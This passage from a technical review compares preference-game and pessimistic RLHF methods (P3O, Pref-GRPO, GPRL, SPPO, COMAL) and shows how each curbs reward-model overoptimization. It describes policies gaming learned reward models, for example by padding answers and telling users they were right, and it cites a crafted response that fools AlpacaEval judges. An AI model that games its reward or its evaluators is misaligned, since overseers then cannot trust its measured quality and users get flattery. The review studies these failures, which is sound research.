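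The restricted pessimistic method, with α = 0.1, did consistently well, and its advantage was clearest when y3 was very rare in the data. When y3 was a good response, ordinary game methods could do better because they could learn this from even a few comparisons. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend restricted pessimism as a safe default when the true preferences are unknown.

The test favours P3O in two ways. The experimenters measured success by the worst win rate against covered responses only, ignoring any response with a probability below 5%. They also set the range of plausible preferences just wide enough to include the true ones, which no developer could do in practice.

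### Summaries and helpful answers

The main experiments used two language tasks. In the first, a policy with 770 million parameters wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, with reward and preference models of 3 billion parameters. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote the next reply in a conversation between a person and an assistant, with reward and preference models of the same size. The reward and preference models learned from human comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, judged each pair of outputs in both orders.

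Four of the methods form a rough grid:

| | Learned reward model | Learned preference model |
|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | REINFORCE | Nash-EMA |
| Pessimism | PRPO | P3O |

REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, maximized the reward minus a KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues also ran DPO. For the methods without pessimism, they tried KL penalties from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the strength that did best with the judge. P3O and PRPO used only a KL penalty of 0.00001, so they relied almost entirely on pessimism.

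On summaries, every method kept improving by its own training measure. REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods on that measure, but the judge ranked it below them. With a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE showed ordinary overoptimization of a reward model, as its predicted win rate against the reference policy stayed close to 100% while the judge rated its summaries steadily worse.

Nash-EMA, which optimizes a preference game, also overoptimized. Even at its best penalty strength, its win rate against the reference policy levelled off below those of P3O and PRPO, and its summaries grew much longer than those in the dataset. The summaries from P3O and PRPO settled near the average length of those that human raters had preferred.

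KL divergence was a poor predictor of these results. According to the paper's main text, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O but still wrote longer summaries, although P3O is described as having the lower divergence in a figure caption.

The changes were more obvious on the helpfulness task. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE wrote answers 40–50% longer than those of the pessimistic policies, P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. The pessimistic policies used lists at a rate closer to the data's, though their answers were also longer than those in the data.

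In one hand-picked sample, a user who has been asking about large lakes says thank you. The reference policy and P3O both reply that the user is welcome. Nash-EMA instead writes a paragraph on the area, depth and coastline of the Caspian Sea. REINFORCE replies "You are welcome", but then tells the user that they are correct and starts listing reasons why the Salton Sea counts as one of the world's biggest lakes.

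### How the judge's taste changes the result

The judge liked Nash-EMA's long answers. On the helpfulness task, Nash-EMA beat every other method under the default instructions, which simply asked which response was more helpful. Gupta and colleagues then asked the same judge to prefer answers that were helpful but not overly verbose. The next table uses each method's best checkpoint, chosen by its win rate against the reference policy:

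| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness, default judge | Helpfulness, concise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-EMA beats REINFORCE | 51% | 71% | 55% |
| P3O beats Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO beats REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| P3O beats PRPO | 53% | 59% | 51% |

One change to the judge's instructions reversed two results. Under the default judge, P3O lost two in three comparisons with Nash-EMA, and a pessimistic version of DPO won 45% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO. Under the concise judge, P3O won a clear majority and the pessimistic DPO won 55%.

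The concise judge is not clearly more trustworthy than the default one. On summaries, the judge's only instructions described it as a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", which favoured P3O from the start. Short summaries can also leave out important information. In one of the paper's samples, a woman who had a baby a year earlier asks why her pelvis and knees now hurt when she runs. Nash-EMA's long summary mentions the baby. The shorter ones from P3O and PRPO leave it out, though it may be the most useful fact in the post.

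Other research suggests that the default judge probably overrated Nash-EMA, but it doesn't show by how much. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same line as the judge used for P3O, favoured the longer answer by 24 percentage points. In another set, only the formatting differed, and Gemini favoured the formatted version over plain prose by 72 points. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, in a sample of 30 pairs.

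But people also like long answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a 17.3% preference for longer responses among AI judges and a 12.9% preference among human judges. If written answers are similar, part of Nash-EMA's advantage would remain with human judges. Newer AI judges may have less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but it used a single benchmark and a different measure from Soumik's, and it warns against generalizing.

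Length can't explain all the results in the table. REINFORCE's answers were about as long as Nash-EMA's and used lists even more often, so a judge biased toward length and formatting should have rated both highly. Nash-EMA still won 71% of the comparisons between them, and 55% when the judge favored concise answers. This is the best evidence in the paper that preference-game training can degrade less than reward maximization when neither uses pessimism. REINFORCE's samples also show odd behaviors that Nash-EMA's don't, such as telling users they were right when they had only asked a question.

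A win rate with a statistical correction for length would have been a fairer test than rewording the judge's instructions, but even that can fail. Tsai and colleagues, who used such a correction, cite an attack in which a fixed, specially crafted response won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the correction. They also cite evidence that AI judges favour policies trained on data from the same model, by about 24% on average. The P3O experiments are less exposed to this bias because the learned models were trained on human comparisons, and Gemini was used only as a judge. But its judgments also determined the penalty strengths and the best checkpoints, so its preferences influenced which policies reached the final comparison.

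### Pessimism, the game or the preference model?

The comparison of P3O with Nash-EMA comes closest to testing pessimism alone. Both use a learned preference model and play against a moving average of past policies, and the main difference is that P3O's preference model is pessimistic. On summaries, P3O won 66% of the comparisons between the best checkpoints and 70% of those between the final ones, so longer training widened the gap. Nash-EMA won 51% and 50% of the same comparisons against REINFORCE, so on this task the game without pessimism did no better than reward maximization.

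The comparison between PRPO and REINFORCE is harder to interpret because PRPO adds an opponent and win probabilities as well as pessimism. The result is also mixed, since PRPO lost narrowly on helpfulness under the default judge.

P3O's lead over PRPO is the strongest result in favour of preference models, and Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that general preference models have an advantage. P3O was ahead in all three settings, but in two of them by only 1 to 3 points over an even split. The clear lead, of 9 points, came from the default helpfulness judge, which appeared to be the most biased towards longer responses. The comparison also provides little evidence about game objectives themselves, because both methods use the same game and differ only in the form of the learned model.

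The experiments leave out Nash-MD, an important competitor. The only game method they tested without pessimism was Nash-EMA, which had done worse than Nash-MD with a small mixture weight in the summarization test by Munos and colleagues. Nash-MD's opponent stays closer to the reference policy, which might have slowed the growth in length. But Nash-MD would still have trained against an uncorrected preference model, so there is little reason to expect it to match P3O, though only an experiment could settle that.

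The reported language experiments also didn't really test the restriction on the rival, which is the main theoretical contribution. Gupta and colleagues set α to zero in them because the reference policy was similar to the source of the data, so the blend would have made no difference. With a KL penalty of only 0.00001, the theoretical rival could have moved almost anywhere, but in practice the rival stayed near familiar responses because it was an average of the policy's past versions. The results therefore support training the preference model against the policy, but they don't show how well Lemma 3.2 describes a language model.

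Pessimism can also prevent reward hacking without a preference game. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic, then maximizes it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and no KL penalty. The resulting policy resisted reward hacking, while a policy trained the same way on the original reward model did not. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the method too cautious by ruling out good policies that were far from the reference policy.

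## Pairwise win rates as the reward in image and language training

The P3O experiments used different learned models for the game and the reward maximizer, so the models could account for some of the differences in results. A cleaner test keeps one scoring model and changes only how training turns its scores into a reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on an image generator in *Pref-GRPO*, which is the best recent evidence that training on win rates can reduce overoptimization.

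### One scoring model, two rewards

Wang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs and scores them. It then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers that output's probability.

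Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, which produced eight images for each of 5,000 training prompts. When they trained it on scores from their main scoring model, UnifiedReward, which rates one image at a time, the scores kept rising but the images became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated around step 160.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A different model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. SPO computes rewards the same way, but its experiments used the true preference rule to decide the comparisons.

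Because Pref-GRPO changes both the reward and the model used to compute it, the key experiment is an ablation that keeps UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward scores the eight images as before, but the higher-scoring image in each pair counts as the winner, and the resulting win rates are the reward for training. In the published samples, this greatly reduced the drift towards dark images.

| | Starting model | UnifiedReward scores | UnifiedReward win rates | Pref-GRPO |
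|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt (UniGenBench) | 61.3 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Composing objects (GenEval) | 62.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| UnifiedReward score | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.52 |

The last three rows come from image-quality models that were not used in training. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check specific details of each image, and its judgments matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

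Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the objective is the key to stabilizing training. Pref-GRPO beat score training by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, but the switch to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of those points. The other 5.1 came with the new preference model.

The quality scores also don't reflect the problem that the ablation was meant to fix. Score training improved all three over the starting model, even though it made the images darker. They also rose under HPSv2, where the UniGenBench score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Either these measures don't capture such defects or the tested checkpoints came from before the worst of the damage. The evidence for less drift is therefore visual, although average brightness would have been easy to measure.

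The policy trained on win rates ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the policy trained on the scores themselves, so it didn't avoid dark images simply by optimizing less. But the paper doesn't report either policy's KL divergence or the total number of training steps, so we can't tell whether the same drift would have appeared with more training.

### What a win rate does to an outlier

Wang and colleagues attribute overoptimization to what they call an illusory advantage. A scoring model often gives similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores turns trivial differences into large advantages. They argue that win rates avoid this because they are spread out between 0 and 1.

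Suppose four responses have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 3.54.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| Win rate | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

When scores are the reward, only the outlier gets a positive advantage, and training makes the other three responses less likely. With win rates, the outlier still ranks first but has less influence on training, and the response with a score of 3 also becomes more likely.

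The example also shows a problem with the explanation, because win rates also make a trivial difference count as much as a large one. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.10 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is the amplification that Wang and colleagues describe. But both sets also give the same win rates, as do 3.001, 3.002, 3.003 and 3.004, because converting scores to wins discards the size of every gap. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the win rates, so the squared advantages average 1 whether the reward is a raw score or a win rate.

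The benefit in the ablation more likely comes from limiting outliers. In a group of eight, an image with an extreme score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but the best image by win rate gets at most 1.53. If a scoring flaw occasionally gives an image a very high score, win rates reduce that image's influence on the update by up to 42%.

Random errors matter less. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the comparisons in a Pref-GRPO run, and its UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. On average, random flips shrink all the gaps between win rates by the same factor. GRPO's rescaling cancels this shrinkage, so only the extra randomness of individual comparisons remains. They didn't add noise to a run trained on scores, so the test doesn't show which reward tolerates noise better.

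Comparing every pair takes longer, but not prohibitively so. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### The same endpoint by a slower path

If a Bradley-Terry score determines the preferences, the expected win rate of a response y against the current policy π is

W(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over responses y′ from π.

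Because σ is an increasing function, the highest-scoring response has the highest expected win rate under any policy. Each exact update makes that response more likely relative to every other, so without a penalty, training converges to the same response as reward maximization. The ablation replaces σ with a certain win for the higher-scoring response, but the top response still beats all the others. If UnifiedReward gives its highest score to a very dark image, both rewards eventually lead to that image.

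Training on expected win rates does change the path and speed of optimization. For small differences in score, the slope of σ is about 1/4, so without GRPO's rescaling, it takes roughly four times as many steps of the same size as training on scores. For large differences, the win rate levels off. A response with a score of 10 beats one with a score of 3 about 99.9% of the time. Raising the first score to 20 would add almost nothing to its win rate, but it would add 10 to a score-based reward.

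That protection weakens as the policy's reward scores rise. Once most responses score 10, one that scores 11 wins 73% of its comparisons, so training still favors higher scores. Darker images, for example, can keep beating slightly lighter ones. Developers always stop training at some point, so slowing overoptimization can still be useful, especially if real quality improves first. To show that win rates do more than delay overoptimization, an experiment would have to compare the two policies at equal KL divergence and keep training well past the peak in real quality.

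### Scoring several dimensions separately

Umer and colleagues' General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), the method behind the 56.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 mentioned earlier, changes both the preference model and the reward. The preference model represents each response as a point in each of three planes. In each plane, one response's score against another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. The model adds the three scores and converts the total to a win probability with σ.

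The sine allows preferences to form cycles. If three responses lie in one plane, each at distance 1 from the centre and 120 degrees from the next, then each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a win probability of 70%.

For each response, GPRL averages its scores against the other seven in the group, separately for each plane. It rescales each plane's averages to have a standard deviation of 1, then adds the three results to get the advantage. The rescaling prevents a plane from dominating just because its scores are larger. When Umer and colleagues instead rescaled all three planes together, the length-corrected win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.3%, and the average response length, as the benchmark measures it, rose from 1,600 to 2,104.

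They also prove that GPRL prefers a balanced response to one that exploits a single dimension, if the exploiting response loses more in total on the other dimensions than it gains on that one. This guarantee is weak, because a response that gains 2 on one dimension and loses 0.8 on each of the other two still comes out ahead by 0.4. A single score equal to the sum across dimensions would rank the responses the same way.

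Because of the rescaling, GPRL also no longer maximizes the win probability that its preference model predicts. Even if one dimension determines most of the model's preferences, all three still get equal weight. GPRL therefore doesn't aim for the minimax winner of the learned game, and its results are only indirect evidence about preference games.

An ablation on the number of planes suggests that most of the improvement came from balancing several dimensions, rather than from representing cycles or comparing responses in pairs. With one plane, which can already represent cycles, the win rate was 44.2%, only 2.3 points above ordinary GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Two planes raised it to 51.9% and three to 56.5%, while six did slightly worse.

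### What the drift controller adds

GPRL also tracks how much each of the three dimensions contributes to the variation between responses. If the policy starts to exploit one dimension, that dimension's share should grow. When the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training exceeds 0.2, the controller gives that dimension less weight and strengthens the KL penalty. If the shares start out equal, this happens when one dimension accounts for about 65% of the variation.

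The next table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for preference models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't used in training, was the judge.

| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with controller | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| 8B, without controller | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 2B, with controller | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
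| 2B, without controller | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |

Without the controller, both runs show the rise and fall typical of overoptimization. Both already had a general preference model, separate rescaling and a weak KL penalty, so these did not prevent the decline on their own. The run with the larger preference model peaked higher but still lost 8 points by the end.

The controller helps in these runs, though it is unclear how. Without it, the 8B run's drift was only 0.11 after three passes, well below the threshold, but the win rate had already fallen by 3 points. Even with the threshold set at 0.4, the controller gave a win rate of 55.6% after three passes, compared with 52.8% without it. Either drift was higher at some point during training, or some of these differences are ordinary variation between runs.

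Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL can't correct for a quality that its preference model doesn't represent, and that rescaling can amplify the model's biases. They don't prove that the controller makes training converge, and some settings could make it oscillate. The main experiments used one starting policy, one preference dataset and one set of training prompts. In preliminary runs with three other starting policies, GPRL improved the win rate by 11 to 34 points, but those runs used the same preference model.

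### Repeated self-play under an outside judge

Researchers more often train language models in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a preference model compares the answers, and the next policy is trained on the results. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, a widely used method of this kind that is separate from SPO.

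SPPO samples five answers to each prompt and estimates each answer's win rate against the others. It then trains the new policy so that, for each selected answer,

log(new probability / old probability) ≈ η · (win rate − 1/2).

Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less than half. As with SPO, the convergence guarantee covers only the average of all the policies. Nothing keeps the policy close to the original model, because each round measures change only from the previous round's policy.

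Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on Mistral-7B, with about 20,000 prompts per round. They also ran repeated DPO and IPO, a related method that replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. All three methods used comparisons from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, and learned from the best and worst of the five answers. The next table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

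| Round | SPPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) |
| 1 | 24.8% (1,855) | 23.8% (1,723) | 23.8% (1,693) |
| 2 | 26.9% (2,019) | 24.2% (2,028) | 21.1% (2,660) |
| 3 | 28.5% (2,163) | 22.3% (2,189) | 20.1% (2,760) |

When PairRM was the judge instead, every method's later policies beat its earlier ones, and the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy. IPO therefore improved on the training measure while getting worse according to an outside judge, which is overoptimization. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

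SPPO and repeated IPO both aim, in theory, at the minimax winner, and they used the same preference model, but SPPO kept improving while IPO declined. DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry scores, ended up between them, so the choice of target can't explain the order.

The loss function might. Let a and b be the scaled log-ratios of new to old probability for the better and the worse answer. When the better answer is certain to win, the losses are

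- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

IPO and DPO depend only on the difference between a and b. With a = −4 and b = −5, IPO's loss is zero even though both answers have become less likely, while SPPO's loss is 40.5. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which PairRM may never have judged. SPPO's advantage may therefore have more to do with controlling where probability goes than with the preference game.

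Choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the final SPPO policy's win rate, from 28.5% to 32.1%, which Wu and colleagues take as another sign that SPPO did not overoptimize. If the policy had learned to exploit PairRM heavily, further selection by PairRM should have lowered the win rate. But selection raised a published DPO policy's win rate by the same 3.6 points, even though that policy wrote much longer answers, averaging 2,736 characters. The test may therefore miss moderate exploitation.

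Three rounds are also few, since *RSPO* (2025) reports that SPPO starts to degrade in the third round and attributes this to overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty towards the reference policy reduced the decline. Stronger penalties led to longer answers, so the penalty doesn't seem to work by keeping answers short. A forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, shortened the answers but also lowered the win rate.

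Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, train image generators through self-play, keeping each new policy close to the previous one for stability and close to the reference policy to limit reward hacking. Their formula mixes the previous and reference policies in the same way as Nash-MD's opponent, then gives more weight to images that beat the previous policy.

### Longer runs under the training judge

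Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for 18 rounds in *COMAL*, the longest controlled comparison. They averaged the win probabilities from two Bradley-Terry reward models and used that average both to train the language models and to judge the main results. This is a good test of how well each algorithm solves its game, but it can't detect mistakes that both reward models make.

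One comparison tested repeated IPO, which limits only how far each round moves from the last, against INPO, which also has a KL penalty towards the starting model. With weak penalties, both methods did well for six rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then degraded rapidly at the seventh. Stronger penalties kept both stable for all 18 rounds but lowered their best performance. Qwen2.5-7B stayed stable even with weak penalties.

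The win rate at round seven fell according to the preference source that the policies were trained on, so the decline came from unstable training, not overoptimization as defined here. The fix didn't depend on a pull towards the starting model, since repeated IPO has none and became stable once each round made smaller changes.

Liu and colleagues' method, COMAL, runs INPO for six rounds, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats. In theory, the last policy converges to a minimax winner of the unpenalized game. On Llama, COMAL beat every other method at least 60% of the time, but it used a helpful schedule that the others didn't, with a weak penalty for six rounds and a strong one afterwards. On Qwen, where all methods kept the same weak penalty, COMAL still beat each of the others at least 56.9% of the time.

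An outside judge saw much less difference. These are win rates against a fixed GPT-4 opponent, with GPT-4 as judge:

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama, repeated IPO | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama, INPO | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama, COMAL | 53.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, starting model | 14.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen, repeated IPO | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, INPO | 39.8% | 62.2% |
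| Qwen, COMAL | 42.2% | 63.0% |

Judged by the preference source used in training, COMAL beat repeated IPO 60.2% of the time on Llama. If GPT-4 had shared those preferences and they fit a Bradley-Terry model, COMAL's AlpacaEval win rate would have been about 61%, given repeated IPO's 50.6%. The actual rate was 53.5%, and COMAL did worse than repeated IPO on Arena-Hard and on both Qwen tests. The comparison favored repeated IPO, which was tested at its best checkpoint, while COMAL was tested at its last. All the methods still improved greatly on the starting models, but most of COMAL's advantage over repeated IPO disappeared when the judge changed.

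### How often do AI judges prefer in circles?

The main theoretical reason to prefer a game is that it can handle cyclic preferences, but the training studies provide little evidence of how often their AI judges produce them.

Wu and colleagues point out that PairRM isn't guaranteed to be transitive, but they don't measure how often its preferences form cycles. As an example of inconsistency, they note that the score of A against B plus the score of B against C need not equal the score of A against C. This alone doesn't imply a cycle. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by only 1.5, no Bradley-Terry model fits the scores exactly, but A is still the best response.

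COMAL's preference source can't produce cycles at all. Let d₁ and d₂ be the score differences between responses A and B under the two reward models. A wins more than half the time when

½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂) > ½.

Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is equivalent to σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂), or d₁ + d₂ > 0. A therefore beats B exactly when its two scores have a higher sum. The response with the highest total score is a Condorcet winner, even though Liu and colleagues are right that no single Bradley-Terry model reproduces these win probabilities. Without a penalty, maximizing the sum of the two rewards would lead to the same policy as the game, so the language-model results can't show an advantage from handling cycles. The paper does include a cyclic example with three responses and known preferences, in which SPPO, repeated DPO and repeated IPO moved away from the minimax winner while COMAL reached it.

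Counting cycles in PairRM's judgments would have required no new comparisons. Five answers to a prompt contain ten groups of three, so 60,000 prompts give 600,000 groups. Some of the cycles could come from noise, however. A judge that decides every comparison by a coin toss produces a cycle in a quarter of all groups, and a judge with a consistent ranking but noisy verdicts on close pairs would also produce some. To find real cycles, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons, with the answers in both orders, and see whether the cycles persist.
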